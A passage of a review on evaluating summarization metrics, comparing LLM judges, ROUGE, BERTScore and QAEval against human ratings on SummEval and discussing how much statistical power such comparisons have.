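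Studies of code summarization disagree about whether LLM judges or conventional metrics better match human scores. *Can LLMs Replace Human Evaluators?* (2025) found that conventional metrics clearly beat LLM judges, whose correlations with human scores hardly reached 0.30 and were sometimes negative. *Prompt-Driven Code Summarization* (2026), a review, describes studies in which GPT-4 agreed strongly with people while BLEU and ROUGE agreed weakly. Some of the review's evidence shows only that judges agree more with BERTScore than with ROUGE. That doesn't establish which metric is right, since a judge and BERTScore could share the same errors.

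The most detailed recent look at judges on news summaries returns to SummEval. Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, had two open-weight models score its summaries on a scale from 1 to 5 and compared the scores with expert ratings on 320 of them. They used Krippendorff's α, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance:

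| Criterion | Gemma 3 | Qwen 3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| Consistency | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Fluency | −0.42 | −0.11 |
| Relevance | 0.48 | 0.52 |

The fluency values are probably negative because the prompt asked for text without formatting problems, and all of SummEval's summaries are in lower case. Unlike a correlation, α also penalizes a judge for being too strict with every system, so the judges' ranking could still be sound if they marked every system down equally. The models' internal activations held better information than their scores did. A simple classifier trained on a few dozen features of those activations reached 0.56 for Gemma and 0.60 for Qwen on fluency, though some of that gain may come from recognizing the articles or systems, which could appear in both the training and the test data.

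This study doesn't show whether the judges outperform ROUGE or BERTScore, because it tested neither, and α values can't be compared with the τ values from the earlier studies. Comparing metrics across studies is a general problem. *The illusion of a perfect metric* (2025) found that researchers validate metrics on different tasks and datasets, using different correlation measures and significance tests, and human judgments of differing quality. It also cites a 2024 comparison in which judges did better than older metrics but still had low to moderate correlations that varied widely between methods.

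### How large a difference these studies could detect

With 16 systems, only large differences between metrics can be detected reliably. If two metrics' scores correlate at 0.8 with each other, Williams' test at the one-sided 0.05 level has roughly 80% power when their correlations with human scores are 0.7 and 0.4, or 0.9 and 0.7. Reliably detecting the gap between the judge and BERTScore on arguments, 0.77 against 0.40, would take about 30 systems if the gap held at the system level and the two metrics correlated at 0.4 with each other.

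Pairwise counts overstate the evidence. In the 2022 study, BERTScore ordered about 19 more of SummEval's 120 system pairs correctly than ROUGE-1 did. But each system appears in 15 pairs, so ROUGE-1 could fall that far behind by badly misplacing two systems. The false positive rate of the permutation test behind the 2021 results is also still unknown.

There is even less evidence on question-answering metrics. Neither Wei and Jia nor Haldar and colleagues included one, so the case for QAEval over ROUGE rests mainly on the 2021 tests and on systems now several generations old. Testing ROUGE, BERTScore, QAEval and a current judge against one another would require human ratings of at least 30 current summarizers, many of them close in quality. SummEval has 16 summarizers and REALSumm has 25, all of them older. The new patent dataset from Nguyen and colleagues has 180 rated summaries, enough for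 only nine systems on 20 patents.
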